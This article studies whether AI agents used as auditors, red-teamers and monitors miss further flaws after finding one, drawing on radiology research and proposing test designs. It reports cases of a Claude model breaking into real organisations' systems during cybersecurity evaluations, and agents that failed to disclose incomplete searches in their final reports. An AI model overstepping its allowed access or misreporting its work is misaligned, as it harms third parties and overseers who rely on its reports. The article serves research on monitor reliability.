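# Do AI monitors stop looking after the first problem they find?

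## When finding one problem is not enough

AI agents increasingly work as inspectors. An agent is a language model that completes a task in steps, using tools to do things like open files and run commands, and choosing each step based on earlier results. Software teams use agents to audit code for security flaws. AI developers use them for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to learn where its safeguards fail. Developers also use models as monitors, which read another system's outputs or actions and flag problems. In each of these jobs, there can be more than one problem to find. Human inspectors who find one problem become more likely to overlook another, an error radiologists described in the 1960s. Agents may or may not make the same error.

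Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to audit its checkout code, which has two serious flaws. The login page puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so an attacker can type commands of their own. Most reviewers would spot this within minutes. The other flaw is in the refund code, several folders away. If two refund requests arrive at the same instant, both pass the balance check and the shop pays twice. The agent finds the login flaw, writes a short program that exploits it, explains the cause, proposes a correct fix and stops. Everything in its report is true, but the shop applies the fix and puts the code into service with the refund flaw still in it.

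The report would have been the same if the refund code had been sound and the agent had read every file. The shop needs to know what the agent left unread, and agents often leave that out. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, gave agents large collections of documents and asked for every document that met some condition, such as every medical paper that reports kidney injury from a drug. They ran two OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as agents. In 184 of 200 runs, the agent never acknowledged in its final message that its search had been incomplete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better. In 72 of 100 runs, it warned in its final message that the results might be incomplete, and in 27 others it mentioned only some limitation. Whether agents disclose an incomplete search therefore varies with the model and the software around it, and a customer cannot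 tell from a report's confident tone whether the search was complete.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision and recall measure how good a list of findings is. Precision is the share of the reported problems that are real, or |*R* ∩ *D*| / |*R*|, where *R* is the set of problems reported and *D* is the set of problems present. Recall is the share of the problems present that the inspector reported, or |*R* ∩ *D*| / |*D*|. The shop's audit has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

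The shop can check the precision itself by testing each item on the list. It cannot check the recall, because that requires the size of *D*, and if the shop knew that, it would not need an audit. Researchers have the same problem. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had agents audit a widely used piece of code that lets programs written in Rust call an older library written in C. A separate model, acting as judge, rated only one of the 838 findings false, which is close to perfect precision. But Momeu and Sen could give no figure for recall, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in that code. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of security audits of AI agents, could not establish how many vulnerabilities remained undiscovered in the five agents it examined. Measuring recall requires either material whose problems are already on record or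 planted flaws, which are known problems inserted on purpose so that misses can be counted.

A third measure is coverage, the share of the material that the agent read. Measuring it requires only a log of what the agent opened, not an answer key. Coverage matters because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. When a repository is larger than the window, the agent must choose what to open and can judge the rest only indirectly, for instance by keyword search.

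Precision, recall and coverage can differ widely, as they did in one run from Zhang and colleagues. The collection held 290,956 short documents, each a statement paired with a passage, and the task was to return all of the roughly 11,600 pairs in which the passage contradicts the statement. The agent read a few hundred documents, wrote filtering rules based on cues such as negations, numbers and dates, ran the rules over the whole collection, and refined them over several rounds. It returned 3,260 documents, of which 2,057 were correct, giving a precision of 63% and a recall of 18%. Coverage was only about 1%, because the model saw no distinctive text from nearly 288,000 documents. The rules still found 1,523 of the correct documents without the model ever seeing them, so a search with low coverage can be useful. Even a search with full coverage could miss problems, since a model can read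 a flawed file without noticing the flaw.

All these figures describe a single pass, meaning one complete inspection from a fresh start to a report. A second pass over the same material seldom produces the same list of problems. Momeu and Sen's 24 audits found 51 distinct defects that were not yet public, 15 of which appeared in only one audit.

### Verdict tasks and full-list tasks

Whether the agent in the shop made a mistake depends on what the shop wanted. Some inspections ask only whether anything is wrong. In such a verdict task one solid finding settles the matter, and an inspector who goes on looking wastes money. Other inspections ask for every problem present, and in a full-list task an inspector who stops at the first finding has failed, however good the finding. Both kinds occur in every field where agents inspect things:

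| | Verdict task | Full-list task |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Should the team reject this code update? | Which flaws must the team fix before release? |
| Red-teaming | Can an attacker get past the safeguards at all? | Which kinds of attack get past them? |
| Monitoring | Should someone halt this agent now? | What has this agent done wrong since March? |

Stopping at the first finding saves time in a verdict task. In laboratory searches with at most one target, people who find nothing usually keep looking for about twice as long as it takes to find a target that is there, according to *A Little Bit of History Repeating* (Cain, Biggs and colleagues, 2014). An agent that stops at its first good finding saves computation in the same way. Theory can also justify leaving some problems unfound. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) takes a rule from the study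 of foraging animals. Someone picking blueberries gets the most berries per hour by leaving a bush once its yield drops below the average for the field, even though berries remain on it. The same rule would be disastrous for a radiologist looking for the spread of a cancer, because the tumours left unfound are what matter.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on 117 known vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In "exploit" mode the agent has to drain funds from a contract, so it can see when it has succeeded. In "detect" mode it has to audit the code, and its score is the share of the vulnerabilities found by human auditors that it also finds. Agents did best in exploit mode, and in detect mode they sometimes stopped after a single issue. The difference in goals may explain these results, but attacking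 a contract and auditing one differ in other ways too.

A monitor that intervenes in real time can stop at the first problem, but a review after the fact may need to find every one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists real-time monitoring of this kind among the layers of defence that the company's security tests had needed. One flag is enough for such a monitor to stop a session, and a second flag on the same session would change nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out of a review after the fact. The company went through the transcripts of its tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The first case was enough to show that this had happened, but finding a break-in at one organisation doesn't help another whose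 systems were also entered, so the list had to be complete. SecurityWeek reported, however, that the scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had left out a separate batch, which Anthropic came across in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. That batch contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

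Problems can go unfixed when someone asks a yes-or-no question but treats the answer as a full list. If a repository's owner asks "Is there a security problem in this repository?", then "yes, in the login page" is a complete answer, but the owner may fix only the login page and ship. The same mistake can happen after an inspection ends. If a monitor halts a session because of one forbidden command and alerts an engineer, the engineer may assume that nothing else went wrong. The reverse mistake only wastes effort. For example, a team deciding whether to reject a supplier's package might ask for every vulnerability in it, when the search could have stopped at the first serious one.

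Radiologists have faced ambiguity for decades about whether finding one problem is enough. If the purpose of reading an X-ray is to separate abnormal images from normal ones, finding one abnormality is enough. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reasoning behind the original explanation for why readers miss a second abnormality. But a surgeon who acts on the reading needs to know about every tumour.

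### Two names for one error

The radiologists W. J. Tuddenham, in a 1962 article, and M. J. Smith, in a 1967 book, first explained and named the error. They called it "satisfaction of search" because they thought that a reader who finds an abnormality becomes satisfied with the meaning of the image and stops searching too soon. Emergency physicians use the term "premature closure", according to Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

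The explanation was plausible, but nobody tested it for about thirty years, according to the review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. The evidence then went against it. Radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on X-rays with one, so they had apparently kept looking after the first find, yet they still missed more. When psychologists began studying the problem in the laboratory, Cain and colleagues proposed "subsequent search misses" as a "more theory-neutral term" because, they explain, "satisfaction of search" does not accurately describe the causes.

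More recent evidence partly supports the old explanation. Hollingworth and colleagues had people look for faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Participants found a hard-to-see face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but only 48.1% of the time when an easy one was also present, and they gave up sooner once they had found the easy one. Stopping early therefore does cause some of these misses, at least under time pressure and in cluttered images.

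For agents, "subsequent search miss" is a better term than "satisfaction of search" because "satisfaction" describes a state of mind, and we can count what a language model overlooks without deciding whether it has one. A subsequent search miss is a failure to find a second target, made more likely by finding the first. Early termination means ending a search for any reason while unread material and budget remain.

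### Three reasons for a missed flaw

In the shop example, the agent may have missed the refund flaw because it found the login flaw first. It might have spent the rest of the audit on other places where visitors type text, or filled its context window with the details of its attack program. If so, the same agent would have caught the refund flaw in a copy of the code with a secure login page, which is the test for a subsequent search miss.

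The search may also have ended early, before the agent opened the refund folder. The agent might have stopped at the same point even if the code had no login flaw. Anthropic's fourth incident was also a gap in coverage. The transcripts were outside the scan, so nothing found in the scan could have distracted anyone from them. The two reasons can also coincide, when finding one flaw makes the agent stop searching. A first find seems to have had this effect on the people searching the forest photographs.

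The remaining possibility is that the agent read the refund code carefully and could not see what was wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent had to find the faulty programs in a large set and did so by running each program on the sample inputs provided. Of the 305 faulty programs, 221 passed every sample test and failed only on hidden ones. The agent missed 197 of those 221, and more of the same testing would not have helped it find them.

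A single case rarely shows why a reader missed something. The medical article *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a cancerous lump in her right breast. A later scan showed a second tumour in the left breast, and when doctors went back to the original mammogram, they found a sign of it that the first reading had overlooked. The article presents this as satisfaction of search, and it may well be. But the sign was an asymmetry, less striking than the dense mass on the right, and a reader might have missed it even if the right breast had been healthy. Finding out would require comparing many cases with and without the first tumour.

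Records of what an inspector looked at can help narrow down why a target was missed. Radiology researchers track readers' eyes and sort misses into three groups, which Wolfe describes as roughly equal in size: the reader never looked at the target, looked at it for less than about half a second, or studied it at length and still did not report it. Agents' logs provide a similar record. When the model had been shown at least half of a relevant document's distinctive text, the agents of Zhang and colleagues returned that document 91% of the time. On three of the tasks, 84% to 98% of the answers that the Codex agents missed were in documents the model had never been shown. On those tasks, the agents missed far more answers by not reading documents than by misjudging what they read. The logs can't show whether earlier finds affected what the agents left unread, because every collection contained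 many targets and there was no version with the first ones removed.

Each cause needs a different remedy. If seeing the first flaw interferes with finding the second, it makes sense to search for the second without the first in view. Cain and colleagues eliminated the error in people by splitting one search into several, with unrelated searches in between. If the agent stops too early, it needs a requirement to read the rest or a better rule for when it may stop. If the flaw is too hard for the model to see, these remedies add expense without helping, and the shop needs a stronger model or a different tool, such as a test that sends two refund requests at once.

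## How to test whether the first finding causes the second miss

Suppose the shop runs its audit 100 times and the agent reports the refund flaw in 45 of the runs. To tell whether the login flaw contributed to the 55 misses, the shop also needs to know how often the agent reports the refund flaw in a copy of the code with a secure login page.

### Three versions of the same code

The test needs three otherwise identical versions of the code: one with only the refund flaw, which the agent may miss; one with only the login flaw, which it tends to find first; and one with both. If the agent finds the refund flaw in 60% of runs when it is the only flaw but in 45% when both are present, adding the login flaw has lowered the detection rate by 15 percentage points. If the agent finds the refund flaw in only 5% of runs when it is the only flaw, the refund flaw is too hard for it even without the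 login flaw. The login-only version shows how often and how quickly the agent finds the login flaw on its own, and comparing it with the version that has both shows whether the refund flaw makes the login flaw harder to find.

Radiologists have used matched images since 1990. According to Adamo and colleagues, researchers copied an image that had a real abnormality, added a simulated lung nodule to the copy, and compared how well readers detected the real abnormality with and without the nodule. Psychologists later built sets of three displays, one with both targets and two with a distractor in place of one target, so that the number of objects stayed the same.

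In code, the equivalent of a distractor is a secure login page of about the same length in the same place. Length and place matter because, in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), models became less likely to detect a flaw as the file grew longer or as the flaw moved towards the end. If removing B also shortens the file or shifts A, the comparison can't isolate the effect of B. The two flaws must also not affect each other when the program runs. If B, the login flaw, gives an attacker a way into the refund code, an agent that investigates B will find A as well, and if B crashes the program, it may hide A. To check for this, whoever builds the test should trigger each flaw separately in the version that has both.

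### Why the obvious comparison exaggerates the effect

The obvious way to measure subsequent search misses can show an effect where none exists. It compares how often the agent finds A after finding B first with how often it finds A in the A-only version. Psychologists measured the effect in people this way for years before Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed the problem in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*.

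This comparison is biased because the same flaw is easier to find on some runs than on others. An agent that opens the refund folder early will find A quickly, often before B. The count excludes those runs because the agent did not find B first, so A was hard to find in a disproportionate share of the runs that remain. The A-only rate includes easy and hard runs, so it is higher than the rate of finding A after B, even if finding B has no effect.

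Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs on the version with both flaws. It finds A 60% of the time and B 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. It then finds both flaws in 540 runs, only B in 360, only A in 60 and neither in 40. If A comes second in half of the runs where it finds both, or 270 runs, then B comes first in 630 runs (those 270 plus the 360 with only B). The agent therefore finds A in 43% of the runs where it found B first. That is 17 points lower than the 60% on the A-only version, even though finding B had no effect on whether the agent found A.

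The correction is to calculate this misleading figure in advance and use it as the baseline. Let P(A) be the share of A-only runs in which the agent finds A, and let *q* be the share of double finds in which A came second. If finding B has no effect, the expected rate is:

expected rate = P(A)*q* / (P(A)*q* + 1 − P(A))

The detection rate for B cancels out of the formula. With P(A) = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the expected rate is 0.30/0.70, or 43% as before. If B is so conspicuous that A comes second in 85% of the runs that find both, the expected rate is 0.51/0.91, or 56%, and the spurious drop shrinks to 4 points. If A always comes second, there is no bias. A subsequent search miss is a shortfall below the expected rate, so given enough runs, an observed rate of 43% would be good evidence of one at *q* = 0.85 but no evidence at *q* = 0.5.

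The simpler way to estimate *q* is to count how often A came second in the runs where the agent found both flaws. But if finding B makes the agent less likely to find A, some of the runs in which A would have come second are missing from that count. This lowers both *q* and the expected rate, which hides part of the effect. The alternative uses only the single-flaw versions and pairs every A-only run with every B-only run. If the agent found A at steps 12, 30 and 41 in three A-only runs, and B at steps 9 and 20 in two B-only runs, there are six imaginary double finds. A comes later in five of them, so *q* is 0.83. Becker and colleagues prefer this method in principle but found that the two gave similar results on their data.

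The formula assumes that, when there is no effect, finding A and finding B are independent across runs. That may not hold for agents. If some runs are much longer than others, agents will tend to find both flaws in the long runs and neither in the short ones, which can hide a real effect.

Becker and colleagues take P(A) from trials with a single target, whereas Adamo and colleagues present the formula with P(A) taken from trials with both. The choice matters because one target might make the other harder to find just by being there, even if nobody notices it. Adamo and colleagues call this possibility the "mere presence effect". The measured drop would include any such effect only if P(A) comes from single-target trials, so a shop that wants to measure the login flaw's total effect on detection should use A-only trials. Showing that *finding* the login flaw causes the drop takes a further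 test.

### What the correction did to published results

Becker and colleagues first applied the correction to two experiments of their own, with 26 and 33 participants, in which people searched for the letters T and O among Qs and misshapen Ls. The usual comparison showed a significant effect in both experiments, but the whole effect came from the calculation. After the correction, the observed rates matched the expected ones, and the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of between 4.5 and 7.35.

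They then applied the correction to data that Adamo, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff had published in 2019, from a search for one dark and one faint T. The usual comparison gave a Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by its spread across people) of 1.63. The correction reduced that to 0.95 or 0.79, depending on the source of *q*. The effect was still large, so the bias alone does not explain subsequent search misses in general. Hollingworth and colleagues have since used the correction in their experiment with faces hidden in forests.

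The 2019 experiment already used matched sets of three displays, and it tried to remove the bias by comparing each second target with the same target alone in the same layout. This reduced the effect size only to 1.50. Becker and colleagues explain that most of the variation in how hard a target was to find came from the searcher and the moment. People found the faint T first in 28% of the layouts when both Ts were present, and they found the faint T alone faster than the dark T alone in 29%. If the layout determined the difficulty, these would be the same layouts, but only 12% of layouts fell into both groups, and chance alone would give about 8%. Agents also vary between runs, so the correction is still needed even when the code is matched.

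The bias may also have affected some of the radiology studies. In a 1994 study of missed fractures that Becker and colleagues quote, the effect was significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the added abnormality. Other radiology studies kept every case and still found an effect.

For a first look at any data set, Becker and colleagues recommend the simpler method of comparing how often people find A when it is alone and when B is also present, without discarding any trials. If the two rates are the same, no correction is needed. This comparison dilutes a real effect because it includes trials in which A came first, but it can't create a false one through selection.

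### Tests of language models so far

No published study of language models appears to have run the full matched test. The closest is an appendix to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems review scientific papers with four planted errors each. The appendix tests whether a blatant error draws attention away from the others. Reviewers detected 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Detection was 4.9 points lower with a blatant error than with a clear one, as a subsequent search miss would predict, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 11.8 points to a rise of 1.2. This is compatible with no effect and also with one as large as the forest experiment found in people. Every reviewed paper had four errors, so there was no single-error baseline. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports that there weren't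 enough resources to create one.

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) tested for this error in images and did not find it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to count one to four Ts among Ls. If finding one T made a model miss others, its counts would be too low. Claude's count was exactly right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5's 99.3%, with no tendency to undercount. This is good evidence about counting identical letters in a small picture, but it may not apply to an agent auditing a repository. Adamo and colleagues report that people make fewer of these errors when the two targets are identical, and an agent has to decide what to open, while Wick's models received the whole display at once.

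Two studies varied the number of flaws in code, and both found large drops in detection. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into source files. The recall of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, fell from 94.4% on C files with one vulnerability to 46.4% on C files with nine. They describe this as the models "giving up" after a few finds. But in Python, the same model's recall rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. They report recall for each group of files, and don't show whether the model missed flaws that it had found when each was alone. Recall in C may instead have fallen because the files with nine vulnerabilities contained harder ones, or because the model asked to insert nine at once did some of them badly.

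Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, came closer to a matched design. They built 376 programs with several bugs by combining bugs they had already labelled individually. GPT-4o identified the line that caused the error in 39.0% of programs with one bug and 20.3% of programs with several. But the second figure appears to require finding every bug in the program, which is harder even if the bugs don't affect each other. A model that finds each bug 39% of the time, independently, will find both bugs in a pair only 15% of the time. Someone could use the data to answer the question by scoring each bug separately and comparing how often the model finds it alone and in combination. Both studies used models that are now well behind the frontier.

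### Scores that hide the effect

Many benchmarks cannot detect a subsequent search miss because they plant only one flaw per item. *ProReviewer* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 115 papers with one deliberate error each, and counts a success if the reviewer mentions the error among the paper's weaknesses. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and adds one realistic flaw to each. Both are sensible tests of whether a model can spot a flaw, but a high score is little evidence of how the model would do on a paper with two flaws.

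Other benchmarks include items with several flaws but give full credit for noticing any of them. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that check citations for invented or incorrect details. One citation can have several defects, such as a false identifier and the wrong authors. Each tool only had to decide whether the citation was bad, which makes this a verdict task. Kim and colleagues compared detection for 430 citations with a single defect and 147 with more than one:

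| Tool | Detected, one defect | Detected, several defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based checker | 74.7% | 100% |
| bibtex-updater, with GPT-5.4 for uncertain cases | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Two of the tools caught citations more often when they had extra defects, and the third caught them at the same rate. These results don't show whether finding one defect makes a tool miss another, because a citation counts as caught if the tool flags any defect in it. A checker that independently notices each defect 75% of the time has two chances to flag a citation with two defects, so it will flag 94% of them whether it stops at the first defect or lists them all.

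The gap matters because real bad citations usually have more than one error. Kim and colleagues found several defects in 79% of the real-world examples they could check, compared with 13% of those they made by altering genuine citations. Their data label each field separately, so they would support a better test. A researcher could make one copy of a citation with a false identifier, one with the wrong venue and one with both, then ask the monitor to list every incorrect field and score each field separately.

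### A protocol for agents

The following protocol is a proposal. It combines the human designs with precautions from recent work on language models.

Each item would have the three matched versions and a fourth with no planted flaw. The instruction would ask the monitor to list every problem, without saying how many there are. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt suggested six, it reported six, five of which were trivial or not errors.

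Every run would get the same token budget, large enough to read all the code and write up several findings. With a tight budget, an agent could miss A because writing up B used its remaining tokens. B would have caused that miss, but a bigger budget would prevent it, so researchers should record how many tokens were left when the agent stopped.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about ten points, like the one in the forest photographs, as a statistically significant result, the test would also need about 370 independent runs per version. Repeated runs on the same item are not independent. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked three times for one planted flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models. The three runs always agreed, so the 72 runs gave no more information than 24. Forty items with ten runs each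 per version would therefore give more information than four items with a hundred.

Researchers should score the individual findings and ignore any total the agent gives. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked GPT-6.1 to list and count the shapes in 50 crowded images. Its list was exactly right for 20 images, but the count in the same response was wrong for 19 of those 20.

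False alarms need counting too, because an agent that flags everything will find both flaws. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) pairs each faulty answer with a matched correct one and subtracts the false-alarm rate from the catch rate. In one condition, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters caught 13 of 42 planted faults but also raised a finding on 18 of the 42 matched correct answers, so its catches aren't evidence that it can detect faults. False alarms can also help explain a drop in detections. Radiologists distinguish a fall in detections alone from a fall in both detections and false alarms, according to Adamo and colleagues. When both fall, readers have become more reluctant to report anything. An agent that has already documented one serious flaw might likewise leave out a second one it doubts.

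Researchers should take the order of discovery from the agent's working log, because a final report may list problems by severity. In the audit of medical prediction models, the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 reports that included it, and the reports listed a median of four problems. The auditing model may have found the planted flaw first or judged it the most serious. A log shows the step at which the agent first wrote each flaw down. Sometimes the agent will open both files before commenting on either. Those runs have no clear order, so researchers should exclude them when estimating *q* but keep them in the overall detection rates.

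The log also helps separate the possible causes of a miss. If the agent opens the refund folder less often when the login flaw is present, the login flaw has shortened its search or sent it elsewhere. If it opens the folder just as often but reports the refund flaw less, the problem is in recognising or reporting that flaw. If it rarely opens the folder in either version, its search ends too early with or without the login flaw.

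### Handing the agent the first finding

Even a clear drop in the matched test would leave some doubt about the cause, since the login flaw's presence in the code might cause the drop whether or not the agent finds it. Researchers can test the effect of the finding more directly by giving it to the agent at the start and telling the agent to carry on. They can then choose at random which runs begin with a finding. This avoids the bias that Becker and colleagues identified, because researchers don't have to select runs by what the agent found first.

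It is better to start with the A-only code, where the login page is secure, because if the control runs use code that contains the login flaw, the agent will soon find it there too and the two groups will hardly differ. Half of the runs would begin with a note saying that an earlier reviewer found a login flaw and the team has fixed it, and explaining how the flaw worked. The other half would begin with a note of the same length about a file that the reviewer checked and found sound. The code is identical, so any difference in how often the agent finds A must come from the note. A third group would get the code with both flaws and a note that the login flaw is on record but not yet fixed. Comparing this group with the first would show whether it matters that the known flaw is still there. It seems to matter for people, who miss fewer second targets if the first disappears once they have found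 it.

Reading about a flaw differs from finding it, and a short note takes up far less of the context window than an hour of work on an exploit. Researchers could get closer to the real situation by copying a run when the agent records B. One copy would continue unchanged. In the other, they would replace the work on B with an equally long record of checking a secure login page, and put the secure page in the code. This experiment would be impossible with a radiologist. The edited history would have to be convincing, because an agent that noticed a mismatch might spend the rest of the run investigating it.

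## What human inspectors do after a first finding

Researchers can't copy a radiologist partway through a reading, so they have copied the X-ray and added an abnormality to some of the copies. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues ran the first such experiment (*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, 1990). Readers detected the real abnormality less accurately in the copies with an added lung nodule, even though the nodule did not overlap it or change how it looked.

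### How large the effect is

Readers in these experiments usually rate how confident they are that an abnormality is present, and researchers measure accuracy by how well the ratings separate images that have one from images that don't. Researchers can use this measure to tell whether a reader sees less or has only become more cautious about reporting. Accuracy fell in the 1990 study by Berbaum and colleagues. The average drop across readers was statistically significant on both of the accuracy indices they used (p = 0.025 and p = 0.017), but the result was less clear when they pooled all the readers' ratings (p = 0.080 and p = 0.047).

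*Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) cites work by Ashman and colleagues on bone X-rays with more than one finding. Readers detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. Because these percentages compare different findings, the gap may only mean that the second and third were harder to see.

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) did use matched images in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. They simulated breasts with up to two lesions, either masses or calcifications (deposits of calcium), and showed them to 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 undergraduates with none. Participants found 52.2% of the lesions that were alone in an image but only 29.6% of second lesions, and the drop was about the same in both groups. However, the second figure leaves out every lesion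 that participants found first, which is the selection problem that Becker and colleagues identified. If the two lesions in an image were equally hard to find and finding one had no effect on finding the other, Becker's formula would give 35%. So if the lesions were equally hard to find, about 17 points of the 23-point drop come from how the second figure is calculated, and only 6 from participants searching less well after finding the first lesion.

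The effect also depends on which abnormality is easier to see. In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, Samuel and colleagues (1995) had eight radiologists read chest images with simulated nodules and real abnormalities. The real abnormalities made the nodules harder to detect, but not the reverse. Samuel and colleagues concluded that the error affects subtle abnormalities but not obvious ones.

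In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed 20 radiologists 64 digital chest X-rays, each once with an added nodule and once without. The nodules made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.93), but they made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). This reluctance matters because a patient does not benefit when a radiologist notices an abnormality but decides not to report it. When the researchers reanalysed the older studies, which had used film, they found the same reluctance along with a loss of accuracy. They do not know why the loss of accuracy disappeared, but suggest that changes in training and practice may have contributed.

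The error also occurs outside medicine. A 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues reports that in simulated baggage screening with nearly a hundred possible targets, people who had found one forbidden item were more likely to miss another, even when the two were identical.

Code review is the human job closest to an agent's audit, and there the evidence points the other way. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested with 85 developers whether an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug changes what the next reviewer finds. The comments helped reviewers find bugs of the same type that they would otherwise have overlooked, and the study found no change in how likely they were to detect other types. But these developers read about the first bug instead of finding it themselves, and 85 people is a small sample for showing no effect. If half of them saw a comment and each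 had one other bug to find, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 30 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a drop of ten points like the one in the forest photographs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that comments help reviewers find similar bugs than that they do no harm to the search for other types.

### Do people stop too soon?

Researchers have proposed three reasons why people miss a second target after finding the first: they stop searching too early, they keep searching but mainly for things like the first target, or the first target uses up attention they need for the second. All three could be true at once.

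In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers and found that they did not spend less time on images with an added nodule. If readers had stopped at their first finding, they should have spent less time on those images, because they would have come across an abnormality sooner. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the nodule after 18 seconds and the original abnormality after 25. The nodule still made them less accurate on the original abnormality. Cain and colleagues tracked people's eyes in the laboratory and found that searchers rarely stopped right after the first target, which seemed to agree with the timing result.

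But total reading time is a poor measure of how long someone searched. A reader who spends six seconds examining and marking a nodule, and then finishes at the usual time, has searched the rest of the image for six seconds less. In *Satisfaction of search from detection of pulmonary nodules in computed tomography of the chest*, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013) could time the nodule and the rest of the scan separately, because a CT scan is a stack of slices. Their readers were 32 radiology residents and fellows. When a nodule was present, they spent on average 9 seconds more on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest, according to Hollingworth and colleagues. Total time did not change significantly, so the older method would have missed this shift.

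In the CT study, readers missed more of the other abnormalities when nodules were present, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy stayed the same. This is consistent with growing caution, but also with a shorter search, since someone who looks at less of an image will find fewer real abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms. The 2015 chest study has the same ambiguity. Berbaum and colleagues argued that its readers' reluctance did not come from searching less, because the nodules had not affected inspection time (p = 0.58). But if inspection time includes the time readers spent on the nodule itself, they may still have searched the rest of the image less.

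X-rays of the abdomen give stronger evidence that readers can neglect part of an image. When radiologists use a contrast agent to make the bowel stand out, they report fewer abnormalities outside it. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996), in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, tracked the gaze of ten radiologists and found that they spent less time on the regions without contrast. Most misses on these images happened because the readers didn't look in the right place, whereas on plain X-rays they had mostly looked at the abnormality but failed to recognise or report it. The study used cases that had shown the largest drops in reporting in an earlier experiment, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. The bright bowel that drew the readers' eyes also need not have had anything wrong with it.

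A radiologist can search an image too narrowly even without a first finding. Taylor describes a two-week-old baby who had an X-ray to check the position of a feeding tube. The radiologist missed a healing fracture of the upper arm near the edge of the image. Taylor attributes the miss to the radiologist focusing most of their attention on the tube and the lungs.

Differences between people also suggest that stopping early contributes to missed second targets. In laboratory searches, people who kept looking for longer after the first target missed fewer second targets, even after researchers controlled for sustained attention, measured in a separate task. Stothart and Brockmole found that some people probably search longer because they expect a second target. But in their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues judged the evidence for early termination to be mixed. In one of the few studies in which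 radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities, they had only 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped early without the limit.

### Looking at a target and still missing it

Eye tracking sorts missed targets into those the inspector never looked at, those they looked at briefly and those they looked at for longer. Researchers usually count the brief looks as failures to recognise the target and the long looks as decisions that it was not a target. The three groups are roughly equal in size across all misses, but the proportions are different for misses after a first find, and they vary with the type of image.

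In the experiment by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists reading chest X-rays had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Recognition failures were 20% more common when the image had more than one abnormality. The radiologists looked at a missed nodule for some time when it was the only abnormality, but passed over it more quickly when there was another.

*Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect in chest radiography* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998) tested whether readers miss an abnormality because they look at it for less time. Twenty radiologists read ten X-rays, nine of which showed a real abnormality, with and without an added nodule. They looked at the abnormalities they missed for 7.80 seconds when a nodule was present and 7.45 seconds when it was absent. They also looked about as long at abnormalities they missed with a nodule present (9.4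 seconds) as at abnormalities they detected without one (9.5 seconds). These readers spent plenty of time looking at the abnormalities they missed, so stopping early cannot explain their misses.

In letter searches, by contrast, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest that radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas a letter can be anywhere on the screen. People looked at the other half but still missed them, a smaller share than on chest X-rays, perhaps because a T is easier to recognise than a faint shadow on a lung.

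The distinction between failing to recognise an abnormality and deciding to dismiss it is less certain, because a single cut-off of half a second cannot suit every abnormality. When researchers asked radiologists to describe aloud what they were doing, fewer of the misses were conscious decisions than the cut-off had implied. Most of those radiologists had looked at the abnormality without recognising it as one.

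### Searching for more of the same

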